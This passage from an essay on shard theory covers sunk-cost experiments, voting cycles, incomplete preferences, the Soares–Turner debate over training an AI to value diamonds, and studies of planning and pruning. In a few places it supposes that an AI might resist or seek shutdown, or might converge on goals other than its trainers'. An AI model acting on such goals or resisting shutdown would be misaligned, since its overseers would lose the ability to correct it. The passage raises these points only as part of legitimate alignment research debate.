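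Animals and people may also persist because they cannot tell that their prospects have got worse. In *The Role of Discriminative Stimuli in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Navarro and Fantino (2007) had students press a key to earn imaginary dollars. Half of the trials took 10 presses, a quarter took 40, and the rest took 80 or 160. The expected number of presses still needed is 45 at the start of a trial and 70 after 10 presses without a reward, so the best policy at that point is to cancel the trial and begin a new one. Students with nothing on screen to mark the change completed an average of 56.9 per cent of the longer trials, compared with 34.8 per cent for students whose text changed colour. In an earlier version with pigeons, three of the four birds persisted on nearly every trial without a signal, and none persisted when the key changed colour.

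A change of colour is a change of context, so this result is also consistent with shard theory. But a maximiser with a fixed utility function would also sometimes persist if it had lost count. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that much apparent sunk cost bias in people and animals is not a mistake, and that a tendency to persist may help individuals learn. If so, there may be less inconsistent behaviour for any theory of values to explain.

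### When many shards amount to one utility function

Having many shards does not by itself make an agent incoherent. Suppose that every shard gives every complete plan p a fixed bid, and that the agent always chooses the plan with the highest total:

U(p) = b₁(p) + b₂(p) + … + bₙ(p)

U, the total of the shards' bids, assigns each plan one number, and the agent picks the plan with the highest. U is therefore a utility function over plans, however many shards there are. The agent cannot prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because U(X) would then have to be larger than itself. The agent can also be consistent under uncertainty. If each shard's bid for a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its bids for the possible outcomes, U is an expected utility.

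Shard theory can explain incoherent behaviour only by dropping at least one part of this description. The easiest part to drop is the assumption that bids are fixed. If bids depend on the context, so does a plan's total, and the agent may give something up in one context to undo what it did in another, like the person who swapped $500 for $505 and back again. Incoherence could also arise if the agent combines its bids in some way other than adding them, or commits to a plan piece by piece.

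Voting is an example of a different way to combine bids. Suppose three equally strong shards rank three options as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Shard 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Shard 3 | Z | X | Y |

The agent compares two options at a time and takes the one that more shards prefer. Shards 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, shards 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and shards 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Each shard ranks the options consistently, but the agent as a whole prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

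A trader can make money from this. The agent holds X, and the trader offers Z in exchange for X and a penny. If none of the shards cares much about a penny, shards 2 and 3 vote to accept. For another penny, shards 1 and 2 vote to swap Z for Y, and for a third, shards 1 and 3 vote to swap Y for X. The agent now holds X again but has three fewer pennies, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Adding up bids would have prevented the cycle. If each shard bids 2 for its favourite, 1 for its second choice and 0 for its last, then X, Y and Z each total 3, and the agent has no reason to pay for any swap. The shards and their rankings are the same in both cases, so the cycle comes entirely from counting votes. Pope and Turner do not specify how the brain combines bids, so their theory permits such cycles but doesn't predict them.

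Piecemeal planning can cause trouble even when the totals for complete plans never change. Suppose someone is planning a day out with either their brother or a friend, at either the beach or the museum, and their shards' bids add up to these totals:

| | With brother | With friend |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 6 | 0 |
| Museum | 3 | 4 |

A planner that compared all four complete plans would choose the beach with the brother. Suppose instead that it chooses one piece at a time and judges each piece by the average score of the plans that could contain it. If it settles the place first, the museum wins by 3.5 to 3, and the final plan is the museum with the friend. If it settles the company first, the brother wins by 4.5 to 2, and the final plan is the beach with the brother. The result depends on which question comes up first, which looks much like a framing effect.

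The person can still choose inconsistently when the order of decisions is fixed. Suppose they always settle the place first and then learn that the friend can't stand the beach, which rules out going there with the friend, the plan worth 0. The beach is now worth 6 as a first step, so they choose it and go with the brother. Losing an option they were never going to pick has changed their choice from the museum with the friend to the beach with the brother, although both plans were available all along. No fixed utility function over these plans could produce that pattern.

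### Vetoes and gaps in preference

If each shard can veto a change, the agent behaves differently. Suppose the agent can hold A, A+ (a slightly improved version of A), or B. Shard 1 prefers A+ to A and A to B. Shard 2 prefers B to A+ and A+ to A. The agent swaps only if both shards approve.

The agent will swap A for A+, because both shards gain. But shard 1 vetoes any swap of A or A+ for B, and shard 2 vetoes any swap of B for A or A+. The agent therefore makes neither kind of swap, and an observer cannot rank B against the other two, a pattern economists call incomplete preferences.

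An agent that was exactly indifferent between A and B should give up B for A+, a slightly improved version of A. The agent here refuses that trade, so it is not indifferent. It also never trades in a circle, because every swap it makes is an improvement for both shards.

Alignment researcher John Wentworth described this kind of agent in his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, which predates shard theory. He showed that a committee whose members must all agree can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles, including incomplete ones. Each member scores the options on its own scale, and the committee accepts a change if it lowers nobody's score. In the example, shard 1 gives A a score of 2, A+ a 3 and B a 1, while shard 2 gives A a 1, A+ a 2 and B a 3. Two members are enough here, but more complicated preferences may need a larger committee.

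Wentworth's committee members each have a utility function, which is more than Pope and Turner attribute to most shards. An agent without an internal committee can also have incomplete preferences, since it may lack the information or time to work out which option is better. A refusal to trade in either direction is therefore weak evidence for shards with vetoes. Pattison and colleagues connect a similar pattern, the endowment effect, with a dislike of losses. In this effect, people value an object more once they own it, and primates keep a treat when they could exchange it for one they like as much or more. A committee with vetoes would also make an agent reluctant to trade, but it should allow any swap that every member likes.

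### Whether anyone can exploit the gaps

The dispute over vetoes concerns a popular argument that an agent must either maximise some utility function or waste resources. Supporters of the argument cite coherence theorems, which derive a utility function from rules that a sensible agent's preferences should satisfy. In 2019, Wentworth argued that incomplete preferences were an exception. His example was an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, but he saw no way to exploit it.

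In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew this claim and wrote that "incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy". A dominated strategy is one that does worse than an available alternative by the agent's own preferences. Wentworth argued that the committee's members could all gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two swaps the agent is offered. One swap takes one point from shard 1 and gives shard 2 three points. The other does the same with the shards reversed. If both shards keep their vetoes, one of them will block whichever swap comes up. If they agree beforehand to let either swap through, each gains an average of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 point. Both do better with the agreement, and an agent that keeps to it acts as though it were adding up the bids.

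The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued, also in 2023, that there are no coherence theorems of the kind people claim. Some of the theorems they cite assume that preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences that swaps freely whenever it has no preference might give up A+ for B and then B for A, leaving it with something worse than it started with. But it can avoid this by remembering what it has turned down and refusing anything worse, so once it has given up A+, it will not accept A.

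Sami Petersen formalised this defence and proved that an agent can keep incomplete preferences without following a dominated strategy. His agent looks ahead over the whole tree of possible choices and avoids any plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have followed. In the coin-toss case, it would see at the outset that accepting either swap is better than refusing both, and it would follow that plan without coming to prefer one item to the other. Wentworth questioned whether decision trees should be the main model of an agent's environment. Petersen replied that his results assume nothing about the tree's size or complexity, and he asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself, and not just its negotiating parts, would prefer to what it was already going to do.

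Petersen's reply seems right about agents that plan far enough ahead, while Wentworth identifies a real disadvantage for agents that veto each swap as it arrives. Shard theory doesn't specify whether a shard agent's vetoes apply to single steps or to whole plans, so it leaves open which of these agents a shard agent resembles. Thornley has a practical reason to care about the answer, because he has proposed training AI systems to have incomplete preferences about how long they run, so that small changes in their prospects would not give them a reason to resist or seek shutdown.

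### Why reward should limit dithering

Pope and Turner expect a penalty for dithering, as when the baby wavers between the juice and the adult. This penalty also limits incoherence. A planner that kept voting to switch from X to Z, from Z to Y, and from Y back to X would never act, and training should soon change it.

The pressure towards consistency should be strongest where inconsistency loses the most reward, and Macaskill and Hackenberg found this pattern in pigeons. They used a task like Navarro and Fantino's and varied how much a bird lost by persisting. All four birds persisted at a loss in at least one condition, but mostly when the loss was small. In one condition, a bird that always persisted would average 45 pecks per reward, while one that always gave up after 10 pecks would average 21. The birds had persisted in this condition during earlier work. After training in which giving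 up had a much greater advantage, they gave up consistently, even back in the original condition.

The birds' persistence was a bad policy that experience could correct, whatever its cause. Inconsistencies that do little harm, or that seldom arise during training, should last longer. A baby loses out by dithering over juice many times a day, but few people ever meet a trader who profits from their changing views of $500 and $505. Planning might remove some of these inconsistencies without any new reward, if the agent can foresee the harm they will do.

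## The opposing view: planning drives an agent towards one goal

Several critics of shard theory argue that an agent that plans well enough will notice its shards working against each other, decide what it wants overall, and pursue that in every situation. Shards would then be a stage that minds pass through on the way to a single goal. The idea that shards bid on plans might fit babies and simple networks but fail for highly capable AI systems, which worry alignment researchers most.

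### Soares's objections to training an AI to value diamonds

In 2022, Turner described how someone might train an AI to value diamonds. The AI would first build a world model by predicting data, and learn to act by imitating people. The trainers would then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects put in their place. The tasks would grow harder, from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving mazes, always with a diamond at the end. Turner expected the AI to acquire a strong diamond-shard, along with shards for power, games, reward and human approval. He wanted an AI that makes a great many diamonds, though not necessarily as many as possible.

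Nate Soares (2022), in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, doubted that this training would produce an intelligent agent. He argued that if every task is about diamonds, the result is an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. If the tasks require thought, the same rewards also strengthen other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his chess games and mazes do require thought, but he agreed that the agent would develop shards unrelated to diamonds. Training for intelligence therefore creates more shards that compete with the diamond-shard.

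Soares also expected the diamond-shard to form badly. The agent might value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than the existence of diamonds. Turner asked why the agent would value these things instead of diamonds, rather than in addition to them. But he named a badly formed diamond-shard as one of the main ways his plan could fail, and hoped that fairly simple changes to the training would prevent it.

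Two commenters on Soares's essay tested this objection against human evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but gave them separate drives, such as a desire for sex and a wish to protect their children. One doubted that people would stop having children as they became more intelligent and powerful. The other pointed out that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, often because they can satisfy their other drives more easily, for example by using contraception to have sex without reproducing. This fits Soares's argument that a learner can keep its drives after they stop serving their original purpose, although most people in rich countries still have children.

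Soares's most serious objection concerns reflection, when an agent examines its own shards and tries to settle the conflicts between them. He argued that the result depends heavily on how the agent settles them. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by deciding to care more about people who are out of sight, or just as easily by deciding to care no more about the people in front of them than about people in the abstract. The stronger feeling also may not win. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet side with the unease after thinking it over.

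Another commenter suspected that reflection would favour the shards most closely tied to it. A shard for doing science or gaining power is likely to be involved in planning already when the agent first reflects, while a weaker shard may look to the agent like an odd urge to plan around. The commenter's own urge to eat ice cream on sight, for example, affected their behaviour, but they did not expect to conclude after ideal reflection that eating ice cream was a fundamental moral good.

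Turner replied that an agent that judges plans mainly by how many diamonds they lead to will judge a plan to change its values the same way. If a proposed utility function would lead to something other than diamonds, the diamond-shard will bid against adopting it. He thought a shard for mocking rivals could lose because it directly opposes other powerful shards that are active during reflection. By contrast, a shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples compete only for materials and energy, and could share them.

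This answer works if the diamond-shard is strong and active when the agent reflects, which Soares doubts. One commenter proposed treating reflection as a context like any other, so that trainers could prompt the agent to reflect and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. The commenter also asked how strongly a shard formed in mazes would be active during reflection without such training. Experiments could answer that question, but Turner assumes in his story that the shard would be active enough.

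Soares's last objection was that Turner had changed the problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had posed the diamond maximiser as a challenge to design an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing, even if doing so took unrealistic amounts of computing power. They hoped that a solution would show how to aim a mind at a target in general. Turner said that he had never claimed to solve this problem and thought that pure diamond maximisers were unnatural. The two disagree partly about what counts as progress. Soares also expects that the agent won't converge on the goal its trainers chose, because its scattered values will be best satisfied by filling the universe with something other than diamond.

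### A planner that works out what the shards are for

Soares says little about how an agent would get from many shards to one goal. Thane Ruthenis proposed a mechanism in *Value Formation* (2022). His agent starts with many simple heuristics, which play the role of shards, and a world model made up of variables that affect one another. Training then adds a general-purpose search. Given a world model and a target value for some variable, the search finds actions that should bring the variable close to the target. The same search can look for a way to win at chess or to avoid spiders.

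Ruthenis expects training to leave this search under the heuristics' control at first, rather than point it straight at reward. Training improves an agent in small steps, and the heuristics contain much of what the agent knows about acting well, so an agent whose search ignored them would perform worse. The heuristics can set the problems the search works on, steer it away from certain lines of thought, or override the action it recommends. Up to this point, his account closely resembles Pope and Turner's.

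The search works better with the information contained in the heuristics, but it cannot access that information directly. The agent therefore infers it by recording when each heuristic becomes active, imagining how the heuristic would respond in other situations, and working out which variable it tends to control. For example, a heuristic that recommends good chess moves seems to serve the goal of winning at chess. The agent writes this goal into its world model, where the search can plan for it.

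Next, the agent tries to combine the goals it has found. If two heuristics together keep some third variable near a particular value, the agent may decide that it valued the third variable all along. Ruthenis gives the example of a vain man who grew up enjoying expensive cars and silk pillows. He concludes that he really values signs of high status, and would then happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. Goals with nothing in common can stay separate for now, and when two goals conflict, the agent weighs them by the strength of the heuristics behind them.

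Ruthenis gives several reasons for this process to continue. An agent whose goal changes from moment to moment works against its own past and future efforts. Consciously going through a long list of situational rules is slow. General goals are also more useful in unfamiliar places. Someone who wants to satisfy everyone's preferences could still make moral judgements in an alien civilisation, while someone who knew only a small community's customs could not.

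Ruthenis's clearest example comes from an online exchange with a defender of shard theory. A person with a no-spiders shard accepts a bet to spend the night in a haunted house. They don't imagine the night in detail, so they never think of spiders, and past experience hasn't trained the shard to bid against plans like this one. They wake up with a spider on their nose. On Ruthenis's account of learning by reward, the shard can bid against such plans only after this night has trained it to.

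Now suppose the person has already noticed that they avoid spiders and has made avoiding them an explicit goal. Before making any plan, they can require that it involve no spiders. They then reason that an abandoned house probably has some and turn down the bet. The goal affects their decision in a situation where the shard was never trained, without the shard needing to become active.

The defender replied that reinforcement can widen a shard's range before the night in the house. In temporal-difference learning, an agent learns from changes in its own predictions of reward as well as from reward itself. If a line of thought suddenly seems more promising than expected, the learning process can strengthen the concepts that contributed to it. Shards also respond to related concepts. Someone who imagines robbing a jewellery shop thinks of jewels and expensive things, which partly activates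 a diamond-shard. Similarly, the idea of a spider is enough to activate the no-spiders shard, which can then bid against any thought containing that idea, whether the thought is a memory, a perception or part of a plan.

The defender accepted that the shard cannot bid against a plan if the person never thinks of spiders. A person could learn a habit of checking plans for spiders, but the check would achieve nothing unless finding one counted against the plan. According to the defender, the no-spiders shard makes it count. Ruthenis thinks a mature planner can do without such a shard. He borrowed an example from Byrnes in which someone who feels sick still orders a cake for next week, because they know they will want it by then. The person acts on a predicted urge despite a present feeling against it. Ruthenis admitted he was not sure how the system that does this works or why it appears.

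Both were partly describing the same ability, since a learned habit of looking for spiders could protect the person in the haunted-house case whether we attribute it to a planner or to another shard. They disagreed more deeply about whether the planner is a separate thing. Ruthenis thinks it is one fairly simple procedure that can serve any goal. The defender thinks planning is an agent feeding the output of its shards back in as input, as a language model does when it writes a sentence one word at a time. If the defender is right, no independent planner exists to take over from the shards, though the agent as a whole might still become more consistent.

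### How planning shards could gain control

An agent could also move towards one goal without a separate planner, if some shards plan better than others. The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan listed this idea among nine main claims of shard theory in December 2022. For example, a health shard that can plan ahead might steer a person away from a sweetshop. The sweets shard then stays inactive, so eating sweets cannot reinforce it. The health shard keeps directing behaviour and being reinforced, so its share of control grows.

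Chan illustrates the effect with a toy model. Each shard produces a number called a logit, and the agent follows the shard's advice with a probability that depends on how its logit compares with the others. To find the probabilities, one raises e, which is about 2.718, to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. With two shards at 0, the agent follows each half the time. If the planning shard rises to 3 while the other stays at 0, the probability of following the other shard is

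e⁰ / (e³ + e⁰) = 1 / (20.1 + 1) ≈ 0.047

or about 5 per cent. The second shard hasn't weakened at all. If its rival rises to 6, the agent will follow it about once in 400 decisions.

The model ignores context by assuming that both shards are always active. A sweets shard at 0 could still control behaviour in a shop if the health shard happened to be inactive there. Avoiding the shop for a year prevents the sweets shard from growing, but does not by itself weaken it. Chan suggests that training methods that remove unnecessary circuits might eliminate it. The number of shards also affects the outcome. A single shard at 3 prevails only half the time against 20 shards at 0, so one strong planner does not automatically control an agent with many small habits.

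Turner's diamond story contains a similar struggle. Seeking power helps with many tasks, so training keeps strengthening the power-seeking shard, and the other shards have a reason to stop its growth before it displaces them. Chan was unsure whether planning shards would seize control or shards would merge and reconcile their differences, but he expected an agent to act more like a single planner as it became more coherent.

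### Deals between parts that veto each other

Merging could benefit all the shards, as giving up vetoes did in the coin-toss case. Wentworth credits that argument to Soares, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and his co-author David Lorell work it out for two people who have to share a pizza and accept a change of topping only if both prefer it. The people stand for two parts of one agent, and their utilities are:

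| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If John gives up his veto on the first change and David gives up his on the second, they can change from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni.

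Suppose, for example, that David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and receive one offer. They are offered anchovy if they have mushroom, and pepperoni if they have anchovy. With both vetoes, they keep what they have, which gives David an average of 2 and John 1.5. If they give up these vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and their averages rise to 2.5 and 2.

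The terms need to reflect how often each offer arrives. If the offer of anchovy came only a quarter of the time, the same agreement would lower David's average to 1.75, because he would lose anchovy more often than he gained it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by drawing lots when the agreement is made. David could give up his veto with a probability of one quarter. Anchovy would remain as likely as before, and some of the probability of mushroom would shift to pepperoni. Both people would gain 0.125 on average.

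Wentworth and Lorell argue that the parts can keep finding such gains as long as the whole agent prefers one option to another but cannot rank either against a third. When no such case remains, the options fall into ordered groups, and numbering the groups gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell call their argument informal and point out several weaknesses. The two people in the argument look only one step ahead when they trade, yet plan for the future when they make the agreement. They also need to expect the same offers, since otherwise they may not find terms both consider fair.

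In comments on the essay, Thornley turned the first weakness into a dilemma. He argued that an agent that looks ahead, like Petersen's, doesn't need an agreement, while one that doesn't look ahead won't notice what it has lost and so has no reason to change. Wentworth replied that an agent may plan ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley extended his argument to cover uncertain offers but accepted that training might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences from outside. He had also acknowledged "a serious limitation" in his own plan to use incomplete preferences for safety, because an agent with them may have no reason to protect them.

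This argument applies less well to shards than to David and John, because most shards, as Pope and Turner describe them, could not negotiate a contract. The pressure to unify would have to come from training, from a few shards that can plan, or from the agent's reflection on itself as a whole. A contract can make an agent more unified and better off by the standards of all its parts, but something still has to find that contract and put it into effect.

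### Whose utility function, and how soon

Turner accepts much of the argument for convergence. His diamond story ends with what he calls a values handshake, in which the shards combine into a stable utility function that applies everywhere. Suppose one part of the diamond-shard makes the agent admire nearby diamonds, and the agent misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more. It could have acquired those first and admired the nearby ones afterwards, so a policy that got the order right would serve both the admiring and the acquiring parts of the shard better.

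In a later discussion with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, Turner agreed that many kinds of shard-based mind would settle into maximising expected utility. He considered this a fairly mild claim because he thought the shards would make the utility function to serve themselves. An agent that cares about dogs and diamonds would gladly stop daydreaming about dogs at work if this left it with more of both. But it would not adopt a utility function that it expected to fill the universe with meaningless imitations of dogs and diamonds, because its present shards would bid against it.

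Dai doubted that the shards would choose a utility function well. They might not be able to foresee its consequences. They might also choose one that suited them but was disastrous for people, since an AI's shards need not match human values. Competition with other AIs could force the agent to become a maximiser before it was ready.

The choice of utility function could greatly change how an agent divides its effort. Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort, puts d into dogs and m into diamonds, and cares 1 per cent more about diamonds. If its utility is d + 1.01m, it does best by putting everything into diamonds. If its utility is √d + 1.01√m, it does best by putting about 49.5 into dogs and 50.5 into diamonds. Yet at an even split, a little more effort on diamonds is worth 1 per cent more than the same effort on dogs under both functions, so an agent that had only made small choices near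 that point could reasonably adopt either.

Turner's answer to Soares is that the dog-shard would bid against the first function if the shard were active and the agent foresaw that no effort would go to dogs. This depends on which shards still have influence at the time. If planning shards had already steered the agent away from dogs for years, the dog-shard might have little influence. The order of events also matters in Ruthenis's account. Someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but rarely meets one, may decide that they like spiders. If they then move to a country full of spiders, they may discover their fear and decide that they like spiders only from a distance. If they had grown up there, the same three urges might have left them roughly neutral.

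The speed of convergence is also in dispute. The defender who debated Ruthenis thought that working out a complete utility function would be difficult and dangerous for an AI, as it is for people. Someone who values time with their family would not first spend several years calculating exactly how much. An AI that needed a successor could copy itself instead of relying on a utility function that might misstate its values. Ruthenis answered that a sufficiently intelligent system would find the task easy, and that people who take a moral philosophy seriously already attempt something similar. The defender suspected that most of them only add new justifications to old motives. Even on Ruthenis's account, an agent can decide to stop combining its values and accept some inconsistency, which is how he explains people who keep firm moral rules.

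The AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that shard theorists were so keen to reject the idea of a rational maximiser that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner pointed to his diamond story and his discussion with Dai, but said he had burned out before getting past the basics of the theory and had turned to experiments instead. Ngo's essay *Value systematization* (2023) warns against expecting AIs to follow the human example too closely, since they may systematise their values much less than people do. People often try to bring their moral views under a few general principles, but rarely feel the need to do so with their taste in food.

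## Accounts from brain science, and how people cut plans short

Soares, Ruthenis and Turner were arguing about what an agent's shards become once it can reflect. Brains already have to choose among several courses of action, and some accounts of how they do this closely resemble bidding. These accounts differ from shard theory, and from each other, mainly in whether many parts of the brain evaluate the options or only one does.

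### Bids for action in the basal ganglia

The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help select an animal's actions. In 1999 the neuroscientists Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney argued that these structures solve a problem common to all animals with backbones. Several brain systems can prompt different movements at once, but they share one set of muscles. Each system sends a signal to the striatum, the main input structure, and a stronger signal means a more urgent action. The output structures fire constantly, which suppresses every movement. The circuit lifts this suppression for the action with the strongest signal and keeps it in place for the others.

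The arrangement is very old. Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. In 2011, Marcus Stephenson-Jones, Sten Grillner and colleagues reported that the lamprey's basal ganglia have nearly all the components and connections of a mammal's.

This resembles shard theory in that no central authority ranks the actions in advance, and the strength of each signal depends on the situation. Signals from several sources can support the same action, as several shards can support the same plan fragment. Learning also changes the signals, because dopamine adjusts the connections into the striatum when things go better or worse than expected. Critics have used parallels like these to argue that shard theory repeats earlier work.

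But the competing options here are mostly actions the animal could take now, and the circuit releases one of them without assembling a plan from parts. Many of the bidding systems, such as those for fleeing or mating, are also largely innate, whereas in Pope and Turner's account reward builds most shards. The basal ganglia do form loops with the prefrontal cortex, which people use in planning, so the same circuitry may help select thoughts, though the evidence for this is less direct than for movement. Even if it does, that would not show where the strengths of the bids come from, since a single evaluator could set all of them.

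### Byrnes's single value for each thought

Steven Byrnes proposes an evaluator of this kind in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), which divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and striatum and learns from scratch during a person's life. Genes largely specify the innate subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem generates thoughts, which can be plans, memories or interpretations of what the person sees. It also learns to predict how each thought will turn out by the standards of the innate subsystem, which then keeps or discards the thought.

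Byrnes's later series on valence focuses on the most important of these predictions, a single number for how good or bad the thought is. If the number is positive, the thought stays in mind, and if it is a thought of doing something now, the person does it. If the number is negative, another thought replaces it.

In the bakery example, a sweets shard bid +6 for buying cake and a health shard bid −3. In Byrnes's model, the thought "buy cake" would have a single value of +3. Each concept in a thought tends to raise or lower the thought's value, so "cake" might raise it and "unhealthy" might lower it. An observer would see the same choice either way, so if shards only ever add their bids, the two theories are hard to tell apart by behaviour.

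Byrnes agrees with Pope and Turner that people learn most of their specific likes and dislikes through reward, and that these can influence a plan while the person is still forming it. But in his account each thought has a single overall value rather than many bids for and against it, so no part of the person can veto a thought whose overall value is good. He also gives innate drives, including social ones, a larger and more lasting role. In the salt experiment, for example, a change in the rats' bodies made an object they had already learned about attractive without any new reward.

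### Sotala's subagents

Kaj Sotala, a writer on psychology and AI risk, also describes many bidders but gives them more power. His series *Multiagent Models of Mind*, begun in 2019, draws on the basal ganglia account and on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts. Some parts protect the person from painful memories. Sotala explains their function by imagining a robot that has to avoid disasters. The robot would benefit from keeping a record of each disaster and having subsystems that watch for anything similar and can overrule whatever else it is doing.

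On this view, someone may decide to fill in a job application and then spend the evening reading the news, because the decision was only one bid among several. A subagent that learned to expect humiliation from rejection blocks each move towards the application, and the person may not know why they can't start.

Like shards, Sotala's subagents are mostly learned, become active in relevant situations, and influence thoughts as well as actions. They are more like agents than most shards are, because a subagent can have its own beliefs and goals. They can also block one another, which Pope and Turner's account of bidding leaves out. The evidence for subagents is weaker than the evidence for the basal ganglia circuit. Internal Family Systems grew out of clinical practice, and the fact that a client finds it helpful to talk to a protective part does not show that the brain contains one.

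| Account | Who evaluates | What competes | Where preferences come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal ganglia selection | Many systems bid and one circuit selects | Mainly actions | Innate and learned |
| Byrnes | One learned value, which an innate subsystem acts on | Whole thoughts | Learning that innate drives train |
| Sotala | Many subagents, which can block one another | Thoughts and actions | Mostly learning |
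| Shard theory | Many shards | Plan fragments and thoughts | Learning from simple innate rewards |

### People stop planning at a large loss

No experiment has tested these four accounts against one another. The closest evidence comes from a planning game in which people seemed to abandon a line of thought as soon as it led to something bad. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave the game to 46 healthy volunteers in London and reported the results in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*.

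The screen showed six boxes, and two keys moved the player from any box to one of two others. Each move won or lost a fixed sum. One move won 140 pence, most won or lost 20, and a few lost a large sum. The player started in a random box, was told to make between two and eight moves, and tried to finish with as much money as possible. With eight moves there are 2⁸ = 256 sequences. On half the trials, the player had to enter the last two to four moves together without seeing the results in between, which forced the player to plan.

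The researchers set the large loss at 140 pence for 15 people, 100 for 16 and 70 for the other 15. At 140, players could ignore everything beyond a large loss without earning less, because some equally good route always avoided it. At 100, the best route sometimes led through the loss to the large gain, and at 70 it did so more often.

When players in the 70-pence group had only three moves to make from a particular box, they usually accepted the loss to collect the gain. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move plan, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

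Huys and colleagues then compared several mathematical models of what the players were doing. The simplest assumed that they examined every sequence to the end. It gave the higher value to the move the player actually chose 77 per cent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50. A better model allowed the player to stop thinking ahead at any step with some probability. The researchers call this pruning, after the practice of cutting branches from a tree. A better model still used two probabilities, one for stopping after a large loss and one for stopping anywhere else. In this model,

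value of a move = its own reward + (1 − probability of stopping) × value of the best continuation

The best model added one more influence, described below, and accounted for 91 per cent of choices. The comparison penalised models for extra complexity, so the improvement did not come merely from having more numbers to adjust. For 40 of the 46 players, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere.

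Huys and colleagues tested whether players' dislike of losses could explain their choices without any failure to look past those losses. They fitted separate weights for each gain and loss. Large losses counted about 1.4 times as much as large gains, but the model still fit the choices well only with a higher probability of stopping after a loss.

The tendency to stop was also about the same in all three groups, although it cost some of them money. The researchers therefore call it Pavlovian, meaning that an event triggers it reflexively whether or not it is beneficial. Pigeons are similarly inflexible when they keep pecking a light that signals food, even if each peck cancels the food. The evidence that the groups behaved alike is less secure, because they all saw the large loss displayed as the same double minus sign, which may have encouraged them to treat it alike, and because the analysis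 used only 24 rounds per player, after 24 for practice.

The extra influence in the best model is the part of the study that most resembles a shard. One box was often worth reaching because the move that won 140 pence started there. Players who could reach it with moves to spare did so about 90 per cent of the time. With only one move left, going there cost 20 pence and left no move to win the 140, while the alternative won 20. Players still went there about 40 per cent of the time. The model accounts for this by adding a second value to the result of planning, based on how well things had usually gone from each box. Past reward had made the box attractive even when the player's plan gave no reason to go there, much as a juice-shard might bid for reaching into an empty pouch.

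### A later replication

*A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) repeated the game with 30 depressed people who were not taking antidepressants and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned after large losses. The healthy group's estimated probability of stopping after a large loss was about 0.6, slightly higher than in the 2012 study.

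Depression made no detectable difference to pruning (p = 0.75), and the data were nearly four times as likely if the groups pruned equally as if they differed. This result bears on what evaluates plans, because the 2012 study had linked pruning to a separate inhibitory system that depends on the brain chemical serotonin. That study had also found more pruning in people with mild symptoms of low mood. Neither the 2022 study nor an intermediate one reproduced this finding. A separate inhibitory system may still exist, but the evidence from mood now gives little reason to believe in it.

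The replication is also narrower than it looks. The large loss was always 140 pence, so pruning never lost the players money, and the experiment could not show whether they would keep pruning when it did. The best model this time did not include the second value, which drew players to a box that had paid well in the past.

The weights on money also changed. In 2012 losses had counted for more than gains, but now large gains counted about three times as much as large losses. Someone with those weights should accept a loss of 140 to win 140, so the model must include a lot of pruning to explain why people often refuse. Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that the game does not separate pruning from a taste for risk, and suggest measuring that taste separately. The finding that people neglect what lies beyond a loss has held up well, but the exact size of the effect depends on what else the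 model includes.

### Splitting long plans into pieces

People also divide long plans into shorter ones. *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015) studied this with a version of the game in which the large loss was 70 and players made three to five moves. The players set subgoals, planned a few moves towards each, and sometimes took the best-looking next step without searching further. They also came to favour particular sequences of moves, which differed from person to person, and reused them whole.

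*How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015), a commentary on the experiment, compares these sequences to familiar stretches of the London Underground. Someone who works near Tottenham Court Road already knows how to get there and can build a trip to the cinema on that route. Most players' sequences ended with the move that won 140. If no stored sequence started from the player's current position, the player tended to move one step and try again from there.

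One five-move problem shows what this costs. The best route made the 140-point move twice and suffered three losses of 70, for a total of 280 − 210 = 70 points. Players most often chose a route worth 60, which was the second-best available. The formula above shows why the better route might have looked bad. Suppose that a player stops with probability 0.6 after each large loss and never stops elsewhere. Working back from the last move, the best route appears to be worth

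−70 + 0.4 × (140 − 70 + 0.4 × (−70 + 0.4 × 140)) ≈ −44

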